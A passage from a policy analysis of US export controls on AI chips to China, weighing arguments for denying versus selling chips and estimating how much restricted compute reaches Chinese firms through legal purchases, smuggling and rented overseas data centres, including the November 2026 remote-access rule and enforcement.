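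Export controls that leak still raise the cost of compute, as a tax would. Smugglers charge for their risk, deliveries are unreliable and nobody honours the warranty. Suppose this raises the cost by half for a Chinese developer with a fixed budget. The developer can then afford two-thirds as much compute, which the formula above converts into a delay of a little over three months, even though it can get any chip it is willing to pay for. That is far short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, so a defender of denial has to show that the added cost is large.

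Amodei argues that it will rise as AI needs more chips. He writes that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion, and that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. His argument is persuasive about smuggling but much less so about renting chips, which Chinese companies could do openly. Anthropic's own paper cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Under the rules in force until November 2026, a Chinese company that needed billions of dollars' worth of compute had little reason to hide.

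Export controls can also backfire by protecting China's chipmakers from foreign competition. This is a serious objection if Huawei can use that protection to catch up. Sullivan replies that China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, but the controls could still have strengthened it.

### Enforcing the rules or widening them

Supporters of denial disagree about what to do next. Some mainly want the government to enforce existing rules. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes using software on chips to verify that they are not in China, rewarding whistleblowers, and having Congress raise the annual budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from $191 million to $313 million. The paper calculates that smugglers probably made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget from three reported cases.

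Others want the rules to cover more. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic asked BIS to lower the amount of compute, then about 1,700 H100s, that buyers in many countries could import without a licence. Its 2026 paper also calls for rules covering foreign data centres, action against distillation, and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, including the older deep-ultraviolet machines that China can still obtain and the servicing they need. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, also wants controls on key components of chipmaking machines, and pressure on allies not to fill the orders that American companies must refuse. Equipment controls matter to this group because their argument depends on China being unable to make enough chips. Without equipment controls, they argue, a ban on Nvidia's chips would mostly send buyers to Huawei.

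It isn't always easy to tell whether a new rule enforces the existing controls or expands them. Moolenaar welcomed the November 2026 rule as proof that America was serious about "closing dangerous export control loopholes" (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). But the rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries and for a kind of rental that the government had treated as legal. Supporters of the controls also disagree about renting. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, would have America rent chips to China instead of selling them, while Anthropic treats China's use of foreign data centres as a loophole. An American company that rents out chips can cut off a Chinese customer, but it can't take back a model the customer has already trained.

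Sullivan calls his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few of the most sensitive technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. Each added control expands what is restricted. Brookings' *Ball game's over* warns that controls on third countries, a ban on Chinese AI models and limits on Chinese memory chips would mainly isolate American companies.

CFR takes no position, but its analysts opposed the H200 decision for different reasons. McGuire calls chip controls the only American policy able to slow China's AI. Zongyuan Zoe Liu is more troubled by the reversal. She argues that Washington pushed China towards self-reliance by imposing controls and then relaxing them, and taught it that America backs down under pressure. She also doubts that anyone can stop China's drive for self-sufficiency.

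### What would refute the case

McGuire states his assumptions clearly enough for later events to test them. Even in his high forecast, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and has nothing to match the H200 until the end of 2027. Much higher output, or a better chip much sooner, would undermine his argument. However, he mostly compares Huawei with Nvidia, which is too high a standard. Chinese factories could meet Chinese demand while Huawei still made a small fraction of Nvidia's output, and American sales would then stop adding to China's total. McGuire expects demand to grow too fast for Chinese factories to meet it.

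Chinese buyers' behaviour should show who is right, but Beijing's import restrictions obscure what they would otherwise buy. McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation would become hard to believe if Beijing kept refusing better chips for years.

The claim that compute decides who leads is harder to test. Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones despite the controls, which Anthropic attributes to talent, distillation, smuggling and foreign data centres. An explanation with so many parts could fit almost any result, but it implies that the gap should widen once Washington closes these routes. The November rule begins to close one of them. If the rule holds, distillation becomes difficult and Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028, then compute matters less than Anthropic believes.

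Sullivan and Feldman accept that chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China built a good alternative to American chips. If China instead caught up by theft or distillation, the controls would still buy some time.

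## The case for selling, in full or in part

People who favour selling chips to China argue that the controls are driving China to build that alternative. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this case for years, and he and Nvidia would profit if Washington accepted it. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025. A senior House Republican also wants to know whether a woman with whom Huang had an affair, and whom press reports link to Chinese intelligence, influenced Nvidia's thinking. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

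The main advocates in government have been David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who defended the return of the H20 in July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that critics question Lutnick's ties to Chinese companies and his friendship with Huang. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that connects Lutnick's family's firm to a Malaysian data centre that may serve the Chinese company Tencent. Outside government, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations, argues for sales.

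These advocates usually combine three logically independent arguments. They say that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, that revenue from those sales funds American research, and that withholding chips is futile because China builds strong models anyway.

### Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software

Nvidia keeps its customers largely because of CUDA, a programming platform with many ready-made routines tuned to Nvidia's chips. Developers who rely on CUDA have to rewrite and retune parts of their code before a model runs well on Huawei's chips, which use a less mature platform called CANN. Every developer who stays with CUDA adds to the supply of CUDA tools and trained engineers, which makes the platform more attractive to other developers.

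A ban helps Huawei because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, report faults to it and train their engineers on its CANN software. Castro (2026) says in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago, and that Huawei has since used its protected market to expand research and production.

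Huang worries even more about other countries. Chinese developers publish many of the most popular open-weight models. If they tune these models for Huawei's chips, customers in India or Africa may find that Huawei's hardware runs them best, and buy it. Huawei became a leading supplier of 5G mobile networks. Huang told House committees that America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

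In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. By June, Brookings was describing DeepSeek's V4 as optimised for those chips. That description supports Huang's claim that Chinese developers are leaving Nvidia, but it also suggests that they can leave more easily than his argument requires.

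Patel raised a similar objection, pointing out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and that years of selling good cars and phones in China did not tie customers to Tesla or Apple. Huang replied that people can change car brands in a day, while computing platforms last because switching takes a lot of work. He is probably right about small companies that want a model to work as soon as they install it. But large laboratories can pay engineers to make the switch, so the Chinese developers that most worry U.S. officials would be the least tied to a platform.

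Huawei is trying to make switching to its chips easier for everyone. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, reports that Huawei is working on software to run CUDA-based models on its own chips. Huawei's phone operating system similarly ran Android apps until the company was ready to drop Android in 2024.

Huawei's success abroad would also depend on its chips, which SMIC still makes with an old process. Huang says better design can make up for that. He says Nvidia's Blackwell generation is 50 times better than Hopper, although its transistors improved by only about 75 percent. The 50-fold figure can apply only to particular tasks on whole systems, since each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose about 2.3-fold between the H100 and the B200. Huawei can also gain from better design, but Nvidia will be improving its designs too.

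The dependence argument would fail if Chinese laboratories with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips switched to Huawei's chips as fast as laboratories without it. It would be much weaker if laboratories could move a large model to Huawei's chips in only a few weeks with little loss of speed.

### Whether dependence gives Washington any leverage

Rhodium Group quotes Lutnick as saying that the aim of the H20 sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Such dependence is good for Nvidia's business whatever Washington does. But it gives Washington power over China only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply, and buyers who expect that will look for another supplier.

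Suppose a Chinese company thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that Washington will stop sales. The chance of five uninterrupted years is then about 33 percent (0.8⁵), which is very low for a company planning expensive data centres. Washington's reversals over the H20 make that fear reasonable. A cut-off would also end Washington's leverage, because customers would have to move to Huawei and might never return.

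Beijing can also refuse the chips. In December 2025, days after President Trump approved H200 sales, Sacks said China was "rejecting our chips" because it wanted independence (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Chinese companies would mostly like to buy them, partly because Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing. But their government can overrule them, and it has been willing to accept worse products for a long time. Brookings compares the chips with payment cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024.

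Castro acknowledges that Chinese agencies have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules. He may be right that the controls drove Chinese customers away, but lifting them would not necessarily bring those customers back.

### Paying for the next generation of chips

Designing an AI chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so each extra sale helps to pay for the next design. When a Chinese customer buys from Huawei instead, the money pays for a competitor's research. A company that spends a tenth of its revenue on research would spend another $5 billion a year on it if it won the whole $50 billion Chinese market.

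The revenue argument holds only if Beijing would let Nvidia win those sales, Nvidia would have chips to spare, and its research would be short of money without the revenue. The first condition is doubtful for the reasons above, and the second is doubtful because of the worldwide chip shortage. In the quarter to July 2026, licensed H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to EconoTimes.

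Huang gave a reason to doubt the third argument when he told Patel that Nvidia invests in American laboratories that can't afford its chips. A company that can finance its own customers is probably not postponing research for lack of cash. The argument would be much stronger in a slump, when Nvidia had unsold chips, and it is stronger now for any supplier that doesn't have other buyers waiting.

Huang also turns the charge of self-interest against his opponents. He says the controls make one part of the American AI industry give up a market to benefit another, the companies that develop models. This is a fair point about Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the sales would be safe.

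The revenue argument will look very weak if Nvidia's research spending keeps growing for years while China remains closed to its chips. If Nvidia cancelled a chip design or cut research after losing Chinese orders, that would be good evidence for the argument.

### Whether China can manage without the chips

According to Huang, Anthropic trained its Mythos model on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, of a type that is abundant in China. He told Patel that China has enough electricity and empty data centres to make up for slower chips by using more of them, and that its researchers can find more efficient algorithms. Chatham House likewise attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) adds the example of GLM-5,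 which the Chinese company Zhipu developed entirely on Chinese chips. China's state press makes the same argument, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that tighter restrictions won't stop China and could encourage more domestic innovation.

Cheap electricity can make up for inefficient chips only if China can make enough of them. Patel estimates that Huawei's 910C has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, so replacing a million H200s would take two to three million 910Cs, and Chinese factories would also need enough memory for them. Huang says Huawei already ships "millions" of chips, but Patel doubts that SMIC and China's memory makers can produce enough.

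Even if Chinese laboratories can build strong models without American chips, more compute would let them do so sooner and run more copies. Patel gave the example of Mythos, which Anthropic had before anyone else had a similar model, so it could give American firms time to fix the security flaws Mythos found. Huang agreed that America should be first, but called it extreme to treat any sale as a disaster. Patel replied that he was claiming only that each additional chip helps Chinese laboratories somewhat. Huang asked him to admit in return that each additional sale helps American industry. Both claims are plausible, but neither man tried to estimate which effect is larger.

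The futility argument is also hard to combine with the dependence argument. If Chinese chips are good enough, Chinese developers don't need Nvidia, and sales won't keep them dependent. Huang answers that companies buy worse chips when they have no choice. That explains Huawei's sales well, but it means Nvidia's chips are better. He says their advantage is easier programming rather than more compute. But that would save Chinese developers time, so selling them the chips would still strengthen Chinese AI.

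Strong Chinese models alone can't prove the argument that export controls are futile, because with more chips those models might have been stronger or arrived earlier. The argument would be wrong if Chinese developers fell further behind as their chip supply tightened, or if they could build good models but lacked the compute to serve their customers.

### Selling chips a set distance behind the best

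Few advocates of selling AI chips to China would sell every chip. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that Sacks called the H20 "deprecated" and opposed selling the newest chips. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) describes his aim as using lesser chips to take market share from Huawei. Huang, too, says America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country.

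Under the pre-2022 sliding scale, the limit on chip exports to China rose as American chips improved. Rhodium Group describes a newer version in which the limit would be tied to improvements in Huawei's chips instead. The reasoning is that withholding a chip achieves little when the buyer can get an equivalent at home.

Selling the H200 is hard to justify by that second standard. If Patel's figures are right, it is two to three times as good as Huawei's 910C. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called it six times better than the best chip then available to China. The speaker may have been comparing it with Nvidia's H20, which China could buy, because the H200's advantage in arithmetic over that chip is close to sixfold. By either comparison, the H200 would give Chinese developers a better chip than they could get from Huawei.

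Tying the limit to Huawei's progress also gives Beijing more reason to support Huawei. As Rhodium Group points out, each better Chinese chip would bring China both the chip itself and permission to buy a better American one. Rhodium also expected Washington to keep its limits on chipmaking equipment, since Huawei could otherwise expand production while Nvidia competed for its customers.

Selling China only older chips limits the quality of each chip but not the total compute China can buy. The H200 policy also caps the number of chips, at half of what American customers buy, according to Brookings. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could import 500,000, which can do as much arithmetic as 220,000 B200s. That cap is too loose to guarantee a large American lead in compute, even if China can buy only older chips.

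Selling China fewer or older chips would make sense if it kept Chinese buyers from investing in Huawei and did little to improve their models. Rhodium considers it likely that buyers would use the imports to train better models and still support Huawei, in which case the policy would fail.

### How soon AI might become decisive

The February article from Brookings argues that the decision depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it were a few years away and required the best American chips, a blockade might give American companies a permanent advantage. If it were distant, the controls would shut those companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market while Chinese chips improved. The article favored the second case, but AI's progress since then has made the same reasoning a better argument for strict controls.

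Nor does superintelligence have to be likely for denial to be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives while the controls still hold China back, *L* the value of being ahead when it does, and *M* the cost of losing the Chinese market. Denial is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *M*

If the lead is worth 20 times as much as the market, any chance above 5 percent that the controls will produce it is enough to justify giving up the market. An advocate of sales therefore has to show that the lead would be worth much less than this, or that the controls would do little to produce it.

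Huang also told Patel that if the next few years are critical, the world's AI models should be built on American technology during that time. That answer protects Nvidia's position, but when Patel asked how it would prevent a cyberattack by a more capable Chinese model, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

In its June article, Brookings relied less on forecasts of superintelligence. It argued that China cares more about spreading useful AI through its economy than about having the best model, and that a delay of a few months may matter little. But running AI throughout an economy takes a lot of compute, and Rhodium Group warned that the H20, which is good at running models, would help China do this. If widespread use matters most, selling China weaker chips could be a bigger concession than it seems.

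### Trading the controls for concessions

A government might also impose controls to trade them away. The best argument for doing so is that the controls may lose their value. If Huawei will match a chip in two years, Washington could get a concession for lifting the restriction on it now, but not after Huawei catches up.

Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking and AI, from "transactional" ones, meant for bargaining. It counts the limits on chipmaking equipment as foundational and the short-lived 2025 controls on chip-design software as transactional. The H20 ban was harder to classify because Trump officials said in July 2025 that they had intended it as a bargaining chip all along, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

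Washington's decision to give up an export control in exchange for rare-earth magnets is weak evidence that bargaining works. China had restricted the magnets during the same trade dispute, so the United States was only recovering supplies it had a few months earlier. American factories may have needed the deal, but it also taught Beijing that retaliation works.

Controls give little leverage in a negotiation if the other side no longer wants the chips. According to Brookings, the US trade representative said chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026) reported that by September Lutnick was arguing against further loosening because China had not taken up the chips already on offer. Stanciuc quotes Bessent as saying of the controls in November, "We just need them enforced".

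Chatham House objects to bargaining because changes in policy leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. It would rather combine limits on the compute available for training powerful models, restrictions on who may use such models and how heavily, and identity checks for cloud customers. These controls would work only if allies adopted them together. An ally has little reason to make its own companies give up sales if Washington may later trade the restriction away. Bargaining would have a better record if it won a lasting concession from China beyond undoing China's own retaliation.

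## How much restricted computing power still reaches Chinese firms

The arguments for and against selling chips to China both depend on how much foreign compute Chinese firms can get despite the controls. Since 2022 these firms have bought chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the legal limits, smuggled in chips that exceeded them, and rented chips abroad. Only the smuggling was clearly illegal. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the size of each channel. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, examines smuggling in more detail.

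| Channel | Median estimate through 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases, including those before the controls | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

Chips from Chinese designers, including processors that Huawei got from TSMC through intermediaries, add to these. The largest number in the table has the weakest evidence. Analysts can estimate legal sales fairly well from company filings, but smugglers hide their trade, and the big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

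### Chips designed to stay within the limits

Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market, comply with the October 2022 rule by slowing only the links between chips, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and from 900 to 400 for the H800. Slower links matter mainly in large training runs, where chips wait for each other's results, and engineers can avoid part of that delay by having the chips keep calculating during data transfers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted them.

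The October 2023 revision dropped the limit on link speed and tightened the limit on arithmetic performance. Nvidia then cut arithmetic performance instead of link speed in the H20. The chip kept the H100's link speed and had more and faster memory, which the rule did not limit.

Fast memory made the H20 good at running models, at least for small groups of users. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, the H20 reads the model in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 21, however many users share the read. Each user also requires about 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic on the H20 but only 0.07 on the H100. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job determines the total time. Assuming peak speeds, the H20 is faster for groups of up to about 44 users, but with 200 users the H100 is more than four times as fast. Long conversations favor the H20, because the chip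 must also store and reread what each user has written so far. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for this and the standard H100 has 10.

ChinaTalk estimates Chinese purchases of the H20 at about 1.5 million chips, which Epoch AI values at almost $18 billion. These chips equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic performance but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. A count in H100 equivalents, which is based on arithmetic, therefore greatly understates how useful the H20 was to Chinese companies that had to serve large numbers of users.

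Of the 460,000 H100 equivalents that Chinese firms bought legally, about 400,000 arrived after the controls began. The total may be slightly too high, because ChinaTalk's conversion for AMD's MI308X, a rival to the H20, would put that chip at more than twice the legal limit. But the MI308X makes up less than 5 percent of the total. Most of this trade ended in April 2025, when Washington began to require licences for the H20 too.

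### The smuggling cases

In most reported smuggling, a company outside China buys servers as if for its own use, and middlemen send them on to China with false papers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that followed this route.

The biggest case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the company, including one of its founders, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to Chinese customers. They allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to an intermediary company, which sent most of them on to China. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) notes that the indictment does not name Supermicro. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes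 a second case from the same month, worth $170 million.

The allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, are further from proof. Press reports say it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that they went to China. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. As of 11 November 2026, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Singapore's police found no offence, though investigations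 continue (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

Two cases account for most of the alleged chip diversion in Epoch AI's database. Of about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in total, the Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 and the Megaspeed case for 111,000. All other cases add up to less than 30,000.

### From known cases to a total

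Epoch AI first discounts the smuggling allegations. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers, because the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. It counts anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, and assumes that reporting in general is about 80 percent accurate. It then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diversion, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

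Each of these inputs is a range, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median result for diversion is about 530,000 H100e, and 90 percent of results lie between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters more than anything else here. In its simplest form the calculation is:

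total smuggled = known smuggling ÷ share detected

A total of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25 percent imply about 132,000 H100e of known smuggling after the discounts. If that figure stays fixed, the total changes with the detection rate as follows:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,320,000 |
| 25 percent | 530,000 |
| 40 percent | 330,000 |
| 60 percent | 220,000 |
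| 80 percent | 165,000 |

Epoch AI gives the upper end of its detection range as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note, but the difference changes the total by only 55,000. Small differences matter far more at the lower end, where assuming 15 percent detection instead of 10 lowers the total by 440,000. The comparison with fraud is reasonable, because catching a regular smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. But tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much they normally miss, and nobody has done anything similar for chips.

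A second estimate uses evidence from inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal, so dealers advertise and talk to journalists. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It raises the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban in 2025, when the Financial Times found that dealers had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. The result is a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because a few very large dealers could outsell all the others, and journalists may not have met them.

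Epoch AI gets its final figure by averaging random results from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion. The median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both estimates include some extremely high results that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the range, because if a simulation gives 200,000 for diversion and 1.5 million for resale, the result falls between them. This narrowing would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but both rely on press investigations and share several cases. The true range is probably wider than the published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

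Epoch AI also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e. This seems slightly too confident, since the diversion evidence alone allows for totals as low as 180,000. It is much harder to doubt that at least 100,000 H100e were smuggled.

### Other evidence on smuggling

CNAS and ChinaTalk reached estimates of the same order of magnitude. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

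ChinaTalk added its own median estimate for 2025, 312,000 H100e, to CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips. It counted each of CNAS's chips as a full H100e, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were the much slower A100. Epoch AI converts the same chips to roughly 103,000 H100e. Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals comes from 2025. Epoch AI estimates 480,000 H100e for that year, more than ChinaTalk does, because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

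The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. A single new case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median of 240,000 by 30 percent after the Supermicro indictment.

Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because exporters would hide the servers from Malaysian customs but importers would have no reason to hide them from Chinese customs. At the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, $3.2 billion would buy computing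 power equivalent to roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100 chips. Trade records can also differ for legitimate reasons. China may list a server assembled in Malaysia as a Malaysian import even if it came through Singapore, and some of the servers may contain no restricted chips. The gap is still evidence of large-scale smuggling, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how much smuggling is detected.

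C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, and found far less. It identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. At $25,000 a chip, that would be a little over 500 H100s. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are more useful as evidence of who buys the chips. Most of the institutions have ties to China's government and defence industry.

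Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If the compute used for the largest models grows 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a fixed budget that paid double for every chip would fall almost six months behind. Few large developers are in that position, because most can also rent chips.

Smuggling also depends on what firms can buy legally. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025. Nobody knows whether demand recovered after Beijing discouraged purchases. The estimates end in December 2025. Since then, prosecutors have disrupted some of the largest alleged operations, but it is unclear how much of their business others have taken over.

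### Renting chips abroad

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 H100e for remote access is larger than its figures for legal purchases and smuggling combined. ChinaTalk started with known projects, the most important being a group of data centres in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. It then added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

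ChinaTalk calls this "the mother of all uncertainties", but its range is surprisingly narrow, with an upper end only three times the lower. The upper end is seven times the lower for smuggling, which is probably easier to estimate. The multiplier is a guess, and a few large projects in Southeast Asia make up most of the total. Some of the chips may also serve other customers part of the time, so counting them all as Chinese compute could overstate what Chinese firms can use.

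Distance from the data centre should do little to stop Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, although the article cites signal delay as a reason for doubt. During training, chips constantly exchange results with other chips in the same data centre, and the distance to the developer barely affects those exchanges. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models there and take them home. China's limits on sending its users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk suggested.

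Outsiders often find it hard to tell rented chips from smuggled ones. In November 2026 researchers found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such signs could show that a developer used Blackwells, but not whether it smuggled them into China or rented them legally in Malaysia.

### The rule on remote access

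Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That threshold equals about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. To rent a million H100e without a licence, Chinese firms would need more than 1,300 separate data centres, each just below the threshold. They might still run finished models across these sites, but they could not easily train a very large one.

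The rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose networks share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading one large computer over several buildings. It also can't buy chips for local customers and later hand them over to Chinese ones, because a change of use can require a licence too.

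BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule could stop most large rentals or merely give Washington a say in them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see in online shops and on social media. ByteDance needs a great deal of compute for these systems. The same chips can often train a language model, and an inspector would struggle to tell from outside which job they were doing.

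Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the trade is reported monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only this country-based requirement so, as the rule reads, an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to get new chips for large Chinese customers.

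Data centres that already provided Chinese firms with compute above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should worry operators that need new American chips every year more than those content with the chips they already have.

It is too early to see any effect from the rule. Existing rentals can continue until February while their operators apply, BIS has not published decisions on applications, and it is taking comments until 19 January. Even a large fall in rentals might be hard to recognise, because nobody has reliable figures for what Chinese firms rented before. The rule may produce such figures, since it requires data centres and exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. ChinaTalk had called for similar customer checks, partly so that the government could measure the trade.

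### Enforcement

BIS has few resources to enforce all this. CNAS put BIS's enforcement budget at $55 million a year. The budget had fallen in real terms even though BIS's workload grew a lot in 2022, when it took on new controls on Russia and AI chips.

Prosecutions have increased. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, and that monetary penalties are eighteen times as high as under Biden. But the penalty comparison covers all export-control cases, and one or two large settlements could account for most of the increase. The rise in charges could mean that officials are catching a larger share of smugglers or that there are more smugglers.

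How well penalties deter smugglers depends on how likely smugglers are to have to pay them. CNAS thought that several cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. In three smuggling cases that CNAS analyzed, the smugglers probably earned an average of about $47 million per case. If a smuggler has a one-in-four chance of paying, the penalty must exceed $187 million to cancel the expected profit, so $200 million is just enough. If the chance is one in ten, it must exceed $470 million. Prison sentences also deter people whom American courts can reach, but dealers in China are mostly out of reach and break no Chinese law.

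The speed of enforcement also affects how much computing power reaches Chinese firms. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but, by its own account, did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

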